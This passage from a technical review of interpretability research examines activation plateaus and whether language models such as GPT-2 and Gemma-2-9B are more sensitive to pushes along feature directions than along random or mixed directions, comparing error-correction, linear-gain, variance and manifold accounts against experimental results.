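Thresholds can also create sensitive directions without redundancy. Suppose a network has only 768 features, each with its own dimension and a threshold of 3. As before, a push along one feature crosses a threshold at length 3, and a push along an equal mix of two features does so at 4.2. A push in a random direction first crosses a threshold at about 27. This network has no superposition, spread codes or backups, so finding sensitive feature directions in a language model would not show that the model has any of them.

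The error-correction account's prediction about sensitive directions comes from the threshold that removes interference, not from the spread codes that keep interference small. A network could have such a threshold for a reason other than error correction, or it could have redundant copies of features that no threshold protects.

### Correct behaviour and linear features

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote Hänni and colleagues' paper on the theory, doubted that the experiments in GPT-2 provided much evidence about the theory. Chan's argument rests on two assumptions that don't involve superposition. The first is that the model behaves correctly on familiar inputs, where small variations rarely change the correct answer. The second is that the model represents information along directions that later layers read.

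Training a model to answer correctly would explain activation plateaus, the regions around real activation vectors where pushes have little effect. Chan considers a multiple-choice question preceded by five worked examples. Different sets of examples produce slightly different activation vectors, but the answer should be the same. A model whose output changed greatly between these neighbouring vectors would often be wrong. Training does not reward the model for being consistent far from any real activation vector.

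Linear features would explain the sensitive directions. Suppose the current prediction depends on 20 orthogonal readouts with no thresholds. A push of length L along one of them changes that readout by L. A random push of the same length changes each of the 20 by about 0.036L, for a combined change of length 0.16L. The push along a readout has about six times the effect because most directions in a large space barely overlap with the 20 that affect the prediction.

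Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether GPT-2 used superposition, which he had assumed from the start. But he replied that correct behaviour describes what the network achieves and doesn't explain how it stays insensitive. A large gap between the two most likely tokens could keep the top answer the same, but the KL divergence would still reflect the change in probabilities. The final conversion of activations into probabilities might instead have hidden the changes. However, in a quick test, the difference between the two kinds of direction disappeared when the push was made at layer 12 instead of layer 2, so the layers in between must contribute to it.

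The remaining possibility was that later layers shrink a deviation when it starts from a typical activation vector. Heimersheim thought this was the most likely explanation and concluded that some form of error correction was still necessary, although it could be as simple as ReLUs that stay at zero until their input is large enough.

Chan's argument is about why training would favour a robust network and Heimersheim's reply is about the mechanism, so both can be right. But Chan's appeal to correctness on similar prompts doesn't directly explain why a network would resist random pushes. Activation vectors for similar prompts differ along particular directions, whereas a random push mostly moves a vector in directions where real ones hardly vary. The need to tolerate interference does explain this resistance if the interference is spread over many directions.

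In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced part of the mechanism to the MLP layers. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house was big" and "The house was in" and gradually moved the early activation vector for the last word from its value in the first prompt to its value in the second. For some pairs, the output of GPT-2 Large shifted fairly steadily, but for others it stayed close to the first prompt's output for much of the way, then switched quickly to the second's. These plateaus disappeared when the researchers froze the outputs of the MLP layers, but freezing the attention layers made little difference.

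Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the switch sharper. Small effects can compound quickly across layers. If ten layers each shrink a deviation to 0.8 times its size, about 11 percent of it remains, and if they each enlarge it by a factor of 1.3, it becomes almost 14 times as large.

The MLP layers could be applying thresholds to features, as Mendel suggested, or separating whole categories of input. In *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) favour something like the second explanation and report preliminary evidence that the plateaus correspond to differences in meaning. If the layers do separate categories, a direction would be sensitive because it leads to a nearby boundary between two of them, whether or not it represents a feature.

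*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that plateaus appear to be much larger than polytopes, the regions in which no neuron switches on or off and a ReLU network is exactly linear. Neurons therefore switch on or off inside a plateau while the output hardly changes, so whatever keeps the output stable must involve many neurons together.

### Uneven variance

Real activation vectors vary far more along some directions than along others. A direction that stays almost constant carries almost no information about the input, so later layers gain little by using it. Suppose 50 of 768 dimensions contain nearly all the variation and later layers use only those 50. A perturbation in a direction drawn evenly from the whole space has, on average, about 6.5 percent of its squared length in the 50 dimensions, so only about a quarter of its length has any effect. A random perturbation of the same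 length, but with the same variances and correlations as the data, lies almost entirely within the 50 dimensions and has about four times the effect.

On this account, a feature direction looks sensitive because researchers build it from real activation vectors, so it inherits their variance. Any other combination of real vectors should look about as sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim found that the difference between two unrelated real vectors had almost the same effect on GPT-2 as the difference between two random vectors matched to the data's variance. Heimersheim now has less confidence in the earlier result about sensitive directions.

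This is good evidence that variance matters, but it isn't evidence against thresholds. The threshold calculation also gives no advantage to a difference between two real activation vectors if that difference contains a hundred or more features of similar strength. To distinguish the accounts, researchers need to compare directions that isolate one feature with random directions of matched variance.

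Variance alone doesn't predict how sensitive a direction should be, because it has two opposite effects. Suppose activation vectors typically vary by 20 along one direction and by 0.5 along another. A push of 5 is an ordinary change along the first direction, but along the second it is ten times the usual variation and could take the network well outside the range of activations that occurred in training. A variance-based account predicts that the first direction is more sensitive only if it also assumes that later layers hardly use the second.

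### Unequal linear gain

In the linear-gain account, some directions are more sensitive because later layers respond to them with higher gain, with no thresholds involved. For a small push v, the change in a later layer is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output number changes per unit of change in each input number. The gain of a direction is the length of Jv when v has length 1 and points in that direction.

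In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used variance and gain to look for features. They first discarded directions with almost no variance and rescaled the rest to equal variance. They then computed Jacobians to the next layer for every input in a data set and rotated the space to separate high-gain directions from low-gain ones. This let them discard directions that varied a lot but had no influence on the next layer.

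The method isolated relevant features in two small networks, one that did modular arithmetic and one that classified images. In GPT-2 small and a smaller language model, the directions were no easier to interpret than those found from variance alone. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that features do not outnumber dimensions, which may be wrong for language models. The language model results cast doubt on using gain to find features, but a direction can have high gain and make a network sensitive even if nobody can interpret it.

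Linear gain can also explain part of the flat start. When a push changes the logits slightly, the KL divergence is about half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability, so it grows with the square of the push's length. If the KL divergence follows this rule and reaches 0.5 at length 50, it is only 0.02 at length 10, even without a threshold in the network. The distance between activation vectors in a late layer is a better test for a threshold, because in a linear network it grows in direct proportion to the push's length.

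A constant gain doesn't explain the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, because Shinkle and Heimersheim found them when measuring distances rather than KL divergence. They also found that the overall size of the MLP Jacobians was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary between them. A gain that depends on the starting point could produce this pattern, but explaining why the gain changes would again involve thresholds or something like them.

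According to Lee and Heimersheim, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic observed that removing an active feature has a much greater effect than doubling it. If later layers responded linearly, the two changes would have equal and opposite effects. One would expect the asymmetry if they responded only to whether the feature was on or off.

Superposition further limits what linear gain can explain. Suppose the three feature directions lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, with the first along the horizontal axis. If the gain is 2 along that axis and 1 along the vertical axis, the squared gain is 4 for the first feature and 1.75 for each of the other two. Their average is 2.5, which is also the average over all directions in the plane. In any number of dimensions, if the features are spread evenly, their average squared gain equals the average over all directions, so a linear network can make one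 feature more sensitive than average only by making others less sensitive.

Features may not be spread evenly, though. Those easiest for researchers to test, such as gender or the language of a text, could all lie in a small part of the space with high gain. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compare the sensitivity of single features with that of their mixtures. In a linear network, if f and g are orthogonal unit vectors, the mixtures (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2 have the same average squared gain as f and g, so mixing features does not make them less sensitive on average. With sharp thresholds, it does.

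### Return to a curved surface

In the accounts above, the sensitive directions could be the same for every input. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that later layers may move stray activation vectors back onto a curved surface, or manifold, where the real ones lie. If so, the sensitive directions could differ between inputs.

As a simple example, suppose every real activation vector lies on a circle of radius 1, and later layers replace each vector with the nearest point on the circle. A horizontal push of 0.3 outwards from (1, 0) gives (1.3, 0), which the layers return to (1, 0), so the push has no effect. A vertical push of 0.3 gives (1, 0.3), which the layers move to a point about 17 degrees around the circle from (1, 0), so most of the push remains. The sensitive direction depends on the starting point, and at (0, 1) it is horizontal instead of vertical.

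In 768 dimensions, almost any random push leads off the surface. If the surface has 20 dimensions, only about 16 percent of the length of a random push lies along it. This account explains both why random pushes do little and why some directions are sensitive. It also involves error correction in the broad sense, because small deviations disappear while real signals get through, but the network corrects towards familiar combinations of values instead of applying a separate threshold to each feature.

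Shinkle and Heimersheim cite earlier work by Novak and colleagues, who found that networks are least sensitive near the surface on which their training data lie. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) provides more direct support. It tested artificial activation vectors built from SAE directions. These vectors lacked the characteristic plateaus, even when their SAE directions matched statistical and geometric properties of those in real vectors.

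Heimersheim and Mendel had expected plateaus around vectors made by adding and removing a few SAE features, because thresholds should protect any vector made of a few real features. The later result counts against this view if SAE directions are close to the true feature directions. If they are not, the artificial vectors contained the wrong features, and both accounts would predict weaker plateaus.

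It is harder to explain with a curved surface why one fixed direction would be sensitive for many unrelated inputs. On the circle, a direction that survives at one point disappears at another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim build each direction from one set of prompts and then push the activation vectors of unrelated web text along it. If the direction is sensitive for most of that text, the surface must run in much the same direction at all those points, which makes it hardly different from a space with fixed feature directions.

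### What each account predicts

*Finding features in transformers* (2026) lists distinguishing error correction from Chan's kind of robustness as an open problem, and suggests measuring how the response depends on the number of features in a push. With sharp thresholds, the push length needed for k equal features to cross their thresholds is proportional to √k, while with equal linear gain the length needed typically stays the same. The simplest version of this test compares one feature with a mixture of two. The predictions in the table are for pushes from a real activation vector and cover each account on its own, although a network could combine several.

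| Account | Small pushes | Random pushes | Pushes along one feature | Equal mixtures of two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on readouts | Almost no effect in any direction | Effect only at great length | Early effect after a flat start | Later effect than for either feature, by a factor of up to √2 if the two are equally sensitive |
| Correct behaviour and linear features | Little effect | Weak effect, because few of the readouts in use change much | Strong effect if the current prediction depends on the feature | No definite prediction |
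| Uneven variance | No flat start predicted | Weak if drawn evenly, stronger if matched to the data's variance | No stronger than a random push of matched variance | The same as for one feature of equal variance |
| Unequal linear gain | Change in later layers proportional to the push | Average gain | Strong only where the gain is high | On average, the same squared gain as the single features |
| Return to a curved surface | Almost no effect off the surface, some effect along it | Weak effect, because most of the push leads off the surface | Strong where the feature direction runs along the surface | About the same as for one feature if both run along the surface |

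## Measurements of feature directions against random directions

In early 2024, researchers started by comparing pushes along feature directions with pushes along directions drawn uniformly from the whole activation space. This comparison can't distinguish between the accounts in the table, because they are all consistent with feature directions having a larger effect. Within six months, researchers had a fairer kind of random direction, and some of the most striking results had shrunk or disappeared.

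### Reconstructions that did too much damage

Gurnee used GPT-2 small and an SAE with about 25,000 directions to compare SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Over two million tokens of text, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer.

He ruled out two simple causes of the gap. One was that SAEs tend to produce vectors that are too short. The other was that errors at many tokens reinforce each other, but the gap was still more than twofold in nearly every case when he replaced the vector of a single token. He also compared reconstructions for individual tokens with 500 random points each. Some did about as much damage as a typical random point, and others did far more.

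Gurnee listed an unsuitable baseline among the possible explanations, and the baseline would not have to be very unsuitable to produce the gap. If only 170 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions affected the output, all equally, and the SAE's errors lay entirely within them, that alone could make the KL divergence 4.5 times as large as for random errors of the same size.

A month later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey asked whether a model uses the individual directions in an SAE. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On text where a given SAE direction was active, he set its strength to zero or doubled it, and measured how much the model's loss rose. Changes along SAE directions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. He called uniformly drawn random directions "a weak baseline", because SAE directions probably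 concentrate in the dimensions that matter more, so he added stronger controls. He presented the results as preliminary support for the idea that changing activations along SAE directions is an effective way to change the output.

### Rotating an activation vector by 40 degrees

Heimersheim and Mendel tried to allow for the uneven spread of real activation vectors from the start. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token excerpts of web text and changed the activation vector of the last token after the first layer. In one version of the experiment they added a push of growing length. In another they rotated the vector while keeping its length constant:

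a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·u

Here a is the original vector, ‖a‖ is its length, α is the rotation angle, and u is a unit vector orthogonal to a. Rotation preserves the vector's length, so the network's reaction can't be due to the vector becoming unusually long.

In their first experiment, they rotated real activation vectors and artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Around real vectors, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This plateau is wide, since a rotation of that size moves the vector by 68 percent of its length. Around the artificial vectors, the KL divergence did not follow this pattern.

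The KL divergence makes plateaus look flatter than they are. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues found a step-shaped KL curve even when they perturbed the vector right before the network converts it into logits, where no layers remain to dampen the change. They therefore measured how far the activations in the last layer moved. This distance grew linearly from the start and then jumped. A plateau is thus a region where the output changes slowly, and the network does not completely remove small deviations.

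In the second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed a real activation vector either towards another real one or towards an artificial one with matching statistics. In all the examples they show, the output jumped sooner when the push was towards a real vector. The angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5 separated real from artificial targets reasonably well but not cleanly.

They also pushed activations towards blends of one real target and two artificial ones, and the direction towards the pure real target was the most sensitive. This looked like the peak expected at a true feature direction, but two artificial targets cover very little of a 768-dimensional space. The difference between two real vectors should also contain many features, so it should be possible to change that direction in many other ways without making it less sensitive.

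Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledged that their results might mean little. They wrote that the plateaus really only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", and they asked readers to suggest trivial explanations. Two months later, Heimersheim and a new collaborator found a problem with the second experiment.

### Pushes that erased their starting point

Pushing one activation vector towards another adds some of the target and removes some of the original. Suppose a, b and c are three activation vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Pushing a halfway towards b gives a/2 + b/2, so every feature in a loses half its strength. A push of the same length along c − b gives a + c/2 − b/2, which keeps all of a.

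Lee and Heimersheim argued that pushes of the first kind are a bad standard for judging SAE directions, since a push along an SAE direction doesn't usually erase the original vector. Lindsey's finding that removing a feature does more than doubling it suggested that the erasure could matter a lot. They therefore proposed a new baseline, the covariance-matched mixture:

d = r₁ − r₂

The direction d is the difference between r₁ and r₂, two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activation vectors. The subtraction cancels the mean, so d is more likely to point where real vectors vary a lot, but it doesn't depend on the vector that the researchers are about to push. They also used a real mixture, which is the difference between two real activation vectors unrelated to the original. They scaled d to length 1 before each push.

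The tests used GPT-2 small at layer 6, with about two million tokens and pushes of up to 101 in length. For comparison, two real activation vectors at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Directions that included the subtraction changed the output more than directions that did not. Matched mixtures had a larger effect than evenly drawn directions, so variance matters too. Pushing towards a real vector still had a larger effect than pushing towards an artificial one, but the real mixture had hardly more effect than the matched mixture.

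Heimersheim then added a note to the original report. He wrote that he now had less confidence in the result about sensitive directions and that the difference "may be largely explained by the baseline effects". He did not withdraw the result about plateaus.

However, the subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because Heimersheim and Mendel had subtracted the original vector in both of the directions they compared. A full explanation must also account for why pushing toward a real target has a larger effect than pushing toward an artificial one only when the push also removes the original vector.

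A likely reason is that a push from a to b ends where the network has another definite output, so the output has to switch somewhere along the way, whereas a push along c − b has no particular endpoint. Giglemiani and colleagues found that on the way to a real target, the output changed fastest after 52 percent of the distance on average, and usually between 30 and 70 percent. They suggest that the network treats the vector as the original up to about 30 percent and as the target from about 70 percent. If so, the early response reflects where the push ends and is weak evidence of whether its direction is made of features.

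The choice of measure also affects the size of the correction. Daniel Lee's forum post (2024) about these experiments reports that for pushes at layer 2, subtracting the original barely changed the distance in layer 11 but did affect the KL divergence. It also reports that curves for individual pushes were less clear-cut than the averages.

### Sparse autoencoders against the matched baseline

Most of the excess damage that Gurnee had found disappeared with the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim first confirmed his result for evenly drawn random points. They then moved the vectors by the same distances along matched mixtures, and the KL divergence came much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the two divergences were nearly equal for SAEs of every sparsity they tried. At other layers the agreement varied considerably, and they could not tell whether the baseline, the SAEs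 or the layers were responsible.

Later work has described this result as cleaner than it was. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappears when the baseline is the difference between two random activation vectors. Lee and Heimersheim claim only that the errors are no longer abnormally large, and they leave the differences between layers unexplained.

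Engels and colleagues' findings suggest why some excess might remain. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the original activation vector could predict about half of an SAE's error, though the share varied from 15 to 72 percent among the SAEs they tested. A matched mixture isn't related to the original vector in this way. An SAE that misses an active feature also in effect deletes it, and deletions tend to do more damage than additions. The new baseline might therefore be slightly too mild a comparison for SAE errors.

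Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activation vectors along single SAE directions that were not active in the text. For every kind of SAE they tested, these directions affected the output more on average than evenly drawn directions did. Compared with matched mixtures, they had a greater effect for some SAEs and a smaller effect for others.

Much of the difference came from sparsity, measured as the average number of directions an SAE uses for each activation vector. Each direction affected the output more in SAEs that used fewer of them. Sparser SAEs may find directions closer to the true features, or, as Lee's post suggests, their directions may just line up better with the directions in which activation vectors vary most.

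The kind of training also mattered. Among SAEs that used about 30 directions per vector, the purely end-to-end one, which was trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation vector itself, had the directions with the least effect. The researchers had expected a different result, since training on the output should favor the directions that matter most for it. Directions from a variant that also had to reproduce later layers had less effect than those from ordinary SAEs for short pushes, but the difference shrank as the pushes grew longer.

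Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the space, including parts that real activation vectors hardly use. They also caution that SAEs using equal numbers of directions may not be comparable, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same sparsity. Either way, the experiment shows that a method can choose directions to preserve the model's output without finding sensitive ones.

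A similar dispute about baselines concerns whether SAE directions are features at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal SAEs with versions in which some weights keep their random starting values throughout training. These versions remained competitive on four common measures of quality. An SAE can therefore score well without having learned much about the model's features, so a test with SAE directions is weak evidence about whether true features are sensitive, whatever the result.

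### Building activation vectors out of SAE directions

If activation vectors are just sums of feature directions, and an SAE has found those directions, then an artificial sum of them should behave like a real activation vector. To test this, Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial vectors in three ways for GPT-2 small, again after the first layer. Each method copied the strengths of the SAE directions in a real activation vector but replaced the directions.

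The simplest method chose the new directions at random. The second replaced each direction with another that was active about equally often in text. The third was also meant to reproduce some of the geometry, by choosing directions whose overlaps with the strongest direction were roughly the same as in the real vector.

They pushed real activation vectors towards each kind of target and recorded where the distance in the last layer grew fastest. The table gives the averages, first as the length of the push and then as a share of the way to the target. The lengths are their step counts multiplied by the step length of 0.5.

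| Target | Length of push | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation vector | 20.6 | 52% |
| Artificial vector with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 | 65% |
| SAE directions chosen at random | 25.7 | 55% |
| SAE directions matched for frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| SAE directions matched for frequency and overlap | 21.7 | 56% |

When pushes are measured by length, only the most elaborate recipe comes close to real vectors, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real vectors are more than a "bag of SAE latents". But targets made with this recipe also lie closer to the starting point, so a shorter push gets halfway to them. When pushes are measured as a share of the distance to the target, the recipe's advantage nearly vanishes, and random directions do just as well. The paper's text ranks the random recipe below the others on this measure too, but its figures do not support that.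 The lengths of individual pushes also varied widely, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 for most kinds of target.

The remaining differences are between the artificial vectors with matched statistics, at 65 percent, and the sums of SAE directions, which are all at 55 to 57 percent. Every push subtracts the original vector, so the comparison is fair in that respect. These differences suggest that SAE directions capture something about how GPT-2 works beyond the mean and covariance of its activation vectors. They don't show that a single SAE direction is sensitive, because each target combines many of them.

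These combinations were also very uneven. A typical real activation vector used about 21 SAE directions, far fewer than the hundred or so features in Heimersheim and Mendel's rough estimate. The strongest direction made up about half of the total strength, and the second about a tenth. If there are thresholds, a push dominated by one feature should take effect early, so the early response to pushes towards real vectors is not evidence against thresholds.

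Giglemiani and colleagues then pushed real and artificial vectors towards random targets until the distance in the last layer reached 20. Real vectors needed the longest pushes to reach that distance. Vectors from the most elaborate recipe needed pushes about as long as those for artificial vectors with matched statistics, and vectors matched only for frequency needed the shortest.

Poor SAE directions are probably not the only reason for this. When the researchers started from an SAE's reconstructions of real vectors, they found plateaus, even though these reconstructions are made of the same kind of SAE directions as the artificial sums. The difference must lie in which directions occur together and how strongly. But a reconstruction is also close to a real activation vector, so it may lie on that vector's plateau.

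### Plateaus across models and during training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus beyond GPT-2, in two families of open models, OLMo and Qwen2, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and moved the last token's activation vector in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. They measured how far the last layer's activations had moved at 50 points along the line, as a fraction of the total distance.

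If a network responded evenly, this fraction would rise in a straight line with a slope of 1, and it nearly did in networks with random starting weights. During training, the curves became flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and larger models had steeper curves. The curves stopped getting steeper earlier in training in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one.

The comparison with untrained networks is the best control in this part of the literature, because the architecture, the prompts and the kind of perturbation all stay the same. It shows that the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. It doesn't show why training creates them, and the experiment didn't test random directions or feature directions.

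Janiak and colleagues also mapped two-dimensional slices through the space of activation vectors, coloured by the model's output. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, they separated into solid patches with increasingly sharp borders, and in some maps a patch seemed to split in two.

Whether a path between two prompts' activations crosses a border between regions seems to depend on the prompts' meaning. In the smallest Qwen2 model, moving from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" changed the output almost evenly, as if both prompts lay in the same region. Moving from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in" produced a sharp jump. This contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions and so distinguish even between similar prompts.

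On paths between dissimilar prompts, the model usually crossed only one border between plateaus, but hundreds or thousands of gates in its last layer changed sign between the two ends. A gate is a number that controls how much of a neuron's signal gets through. The gate count excludes other layers and gates that switched and then switched back. These results suggest that plateaus are much larger than the regions in which no neuron switches.

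Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later described plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, their main model. The two groups perturbed activations in different ways and may have used different versions of Gemma, so Gemma may not be a real exception.

### Where the plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim, whose experiments on GPT-2 Large traced the plateaus to the MLP layers, also varied the layer at which they changed the activation vector and the layer at which they measured the result. The number of layers between the two mattered most. Plateaus still formed when they intervened late in the network, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular layer, though early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

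Freezing the attention layers hardly changed the plateaus, which suggests that attention was not their main cause. It had been a plausible cause because it uses a softmax to decide how much information to take from each earlier token. Once one token's score is far above the others, raising it further changes almost nothing.

Normalisation was another possible cause of the plateaus, since it rescales the residual stream before each layer. A version of GPT-2 Large without normalisation had almost identical plateaus, so normalisation isn't necessary for them. However, its developers made it by modifying and retraining the original model, and the MLP layers may have come to produce an effect that normalisation produced before.

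Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted how many neurons switched between positive and negative at each step along a path. After they adjusted for step size, switches were moderately more frequent at the border between two plateaus than elsewhere. This fits the counts in Qwen2. Neurons switch all along the path, but the switches are closer together where the output changes quickly.

### Directions for concepts in larger models

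Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made the most thorough recent measurements, in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They mainly used directions for known concepts, such as gender and wealth, built from matched prompts rather than taken from SAEs. They rotated activation vectors after an early layer and measured the distance from the original activations at the second-to-last layer, so that as many layers as possible could act on the change.

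In Gemma-2-9B, rotations towards the gender and wealth directions had a larger effect than rotations in random directions at every angle tested. The median difference was statistically significant, but the advantage did not hold for every prompt. At any given angle, a feature direction had a larger effect than the random baseline for at least 63 percent of the 30 prompts.

That random baseline consisted of ten directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, so it has the same weakness as the baselines of early 2024. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built a much stricter control. They took the differences between pairs of activation vectors from unrelated prompts and averaged 30 of them, as they had for the concept directions. The resulting directions reflect the covariance of real activation vectors but don't represent any concept. However, they used this control to test whether single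 directions are more sensitive than mixtures, and their published sensitivity curves for gender and wealth do not include it.

Directions also differ so much in sensitivity that a handful of examples can mislead. Using KL divergence, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found differences of up to about 70 times between the least and most responsive directions. In preliminary tests on several models in 2026, a direction from English to Mandarin had an effect at much smaller sizes than SAE directions, which behaved much like random ones. Changing the language affects nearly every word that follows, so this direction might be among the most sensitive. Expecting the same of a typical feature would be risky.

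The best-supported finding is that plateaus around real activation vectors are wider than those around artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance, and are largely absent before training. Studies also support the finding that networks are more sensitive to pushes toward real vectors than toward artificial ones, but mainly when the push replaces one real vector with another. Networks are at most slightly more sensitive to differences between unrelated real vectors than to matched random directions. Whether they are more sensitive to single SAE directions than to random ones depends on the SAE.

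The evidence so far shows only that the output is more sensitive to directions representing known concepts than to directions drawn uniformly at random. In a simple experiment that is still missing, researchers could rotate the same activation vectors towards concept directions and towards averages of differences between unrelated activations, then compare the angles at which the output changes. They would also need to match each pair of directions for how much real activation vectors vary along them, because this can differ greatly even between directions built in the same way.

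## Whether single feature directions are more sensitive than their mixtures

Comparisons between feature directions and random ones depend on which random directions the researchers choose. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reduced this dependence in their main test by comparing feature directions with mixtures of the same directions. If later layers apply a separate threshold to each feature, a push divided between two features must be longer than a push along either one to have an effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this selectivity feature-specific error correction and measure it with a single exponent, p.

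### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

They model the response to a push v as

R(v) = F(w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + …)

Each f is the unit vector of a candidate feature, each w is the network's sensitivity to that feature, and F turns the sum into the distance the activations move in a late layer.

Suppose two orthogonal features both have a weight of 1. A push of length 1 along one of them gives a sum of 1 for any p. A push of the same length along an equal mixture of the two changes each readout by 0.71. If p is 2, the two terms are 0.5 each and the sum is again 1, so the mixture has as much effect as the single feature. If p is 4, the terms are 0.25 each and the sum is only 0.5, so the push along the mixture has to be longer for the sum to reach 1.

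In general, a push along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive features must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along either feature alone to have the same effect. The table also gives the angle at which the mixture would break the plateau if each feature alone did so at 30 degrees. The factor multiplies the sine of the angle, because rotating a vector by α moves it sideways by sin α times its length.

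| Exponent p | Length of the mixture relative to a pure push | Breaking angle of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 30° |
| 2.4 | 1.06 | 32° |
| ∞ | 1.41 | 45° |

An infinite exponent corresponds to completely independent thresholds, since only the largest readout then matters.

When p is 2, the sum is a quadratic form. Every quadratic form in d dimensions has d orthogonal axes, and its value along any other direction is a weighted average of its values along those axes. Suppose a feature lies on each axis of a three-dimensional space, and the values along the axes are 9, 4 and 1. An equal mixture of the first two features has a value of 6.5, so it is more sensitive than the second or third feature. If the three values are equal, every direction in the space has the same value, so the features are no more sensitive than their mixtures.

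The problem is worse in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. A fourth feature in the same space would have to lie between the axes, so its response would only be an average of theirs. A quadratic response therefore can't make every feature more sensitive than every mixture, and it can't single out more directions than there are dimensions. With an exponent above 2, the response between the axes can fall below the average, so there can be many separate peaks.

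### From rotations to an exponent

Most of the measurements come from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the last token's activation vector at layer 2 from each of 30 five-token snippets of web text. They rotated each vector towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the activations had moved at layer 40. The breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median of this distance over the 30 snippets exceeds a threshold.

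They first tried a single threshold for all directions, but the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive ones crossed it almost at once. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the weaker direction's largest response, so that both directions are sure to cross it.

To mix two directions, they removed any component along the original activation vector and made the two orthogonal to each other. They then rotated towards cos φ·f + sin φ·g, where φ runs from 0 degrees, which is pure f, to 90 degrees, which is pure g. If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles of the pure directions, the model predicts that the breaking angle α at each φ satisfies

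(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

The weights and the function F no longer appear, because the two pure directions already determine them. One direction can be far more sensitive than the other without affecting p.

The exponent p describes the shape of the plateau's edge. Plotting the first bracket against the second gives a quarter circle when p is 2 and a superellipse when p is larger. The superellipse bulges towards the corner of a square and becomes the square when p is infinite. A typical fit used 33 points.

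For wealth and gender, the fitted exponent was 2.40, and the points lay within 1.2 percent of the curve on average. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also checked that mixing these directions makes sense by giving the model the opening "The other day I met someone who" and rotating its activations. When they rotated towards poverty, the model wrote about someone who couldn't buy food. It wrote about a girl with earrings and an engagement ring when they rotated towards female, and about a homeless woman when they rotated towards both.

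### Six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions by averaging differences between matched prompts, as in the gender example. Fourteen represent concepts such as age, honesty, refusal and verb tense. Ten point from English to another natural language, and nine point from English to a programming language. A language model wrote the prompts and people checked them.

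The 33 directions form 528 pairs, but the researchers kept only the 318 with an overlap below 0.1. If two directions overlap heavily, making them orthogonal changes one of them so much that it may no longer represent its concept. At an overlap of 0.1, the altered direction still has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original.

MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"), which Andrew Mack and Alex Turner introduced in 2024, finds directions without labelled prompts. It starts with a direction in an early layer and adjusts it until a push of fixed length along it moves the activations in a later layer as far as possible. Pushes along the resulting directions often change a model's behaviour in interpretable ways. Because the method selects directions for their large effect, that effect isn't evidence that features are sensitive. The exponent is still informative because it doesn't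 depend on how sensitive each direction is.

The third set of candidates was the 33 directions, out of about 16,000 in an SAE, that were most active over 10,000 snippets of web text.

Three kinds of direction served as controls. Principal component analysis (PCA) gave the directions along which the snippets' activation vectors vary most. Random directions were drawn evenly from the whole activation space. Random differences, the stricter control, were averages of the differences between activation vectors of unrelated snippets.

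| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra length for an equal mixture, from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.5% |

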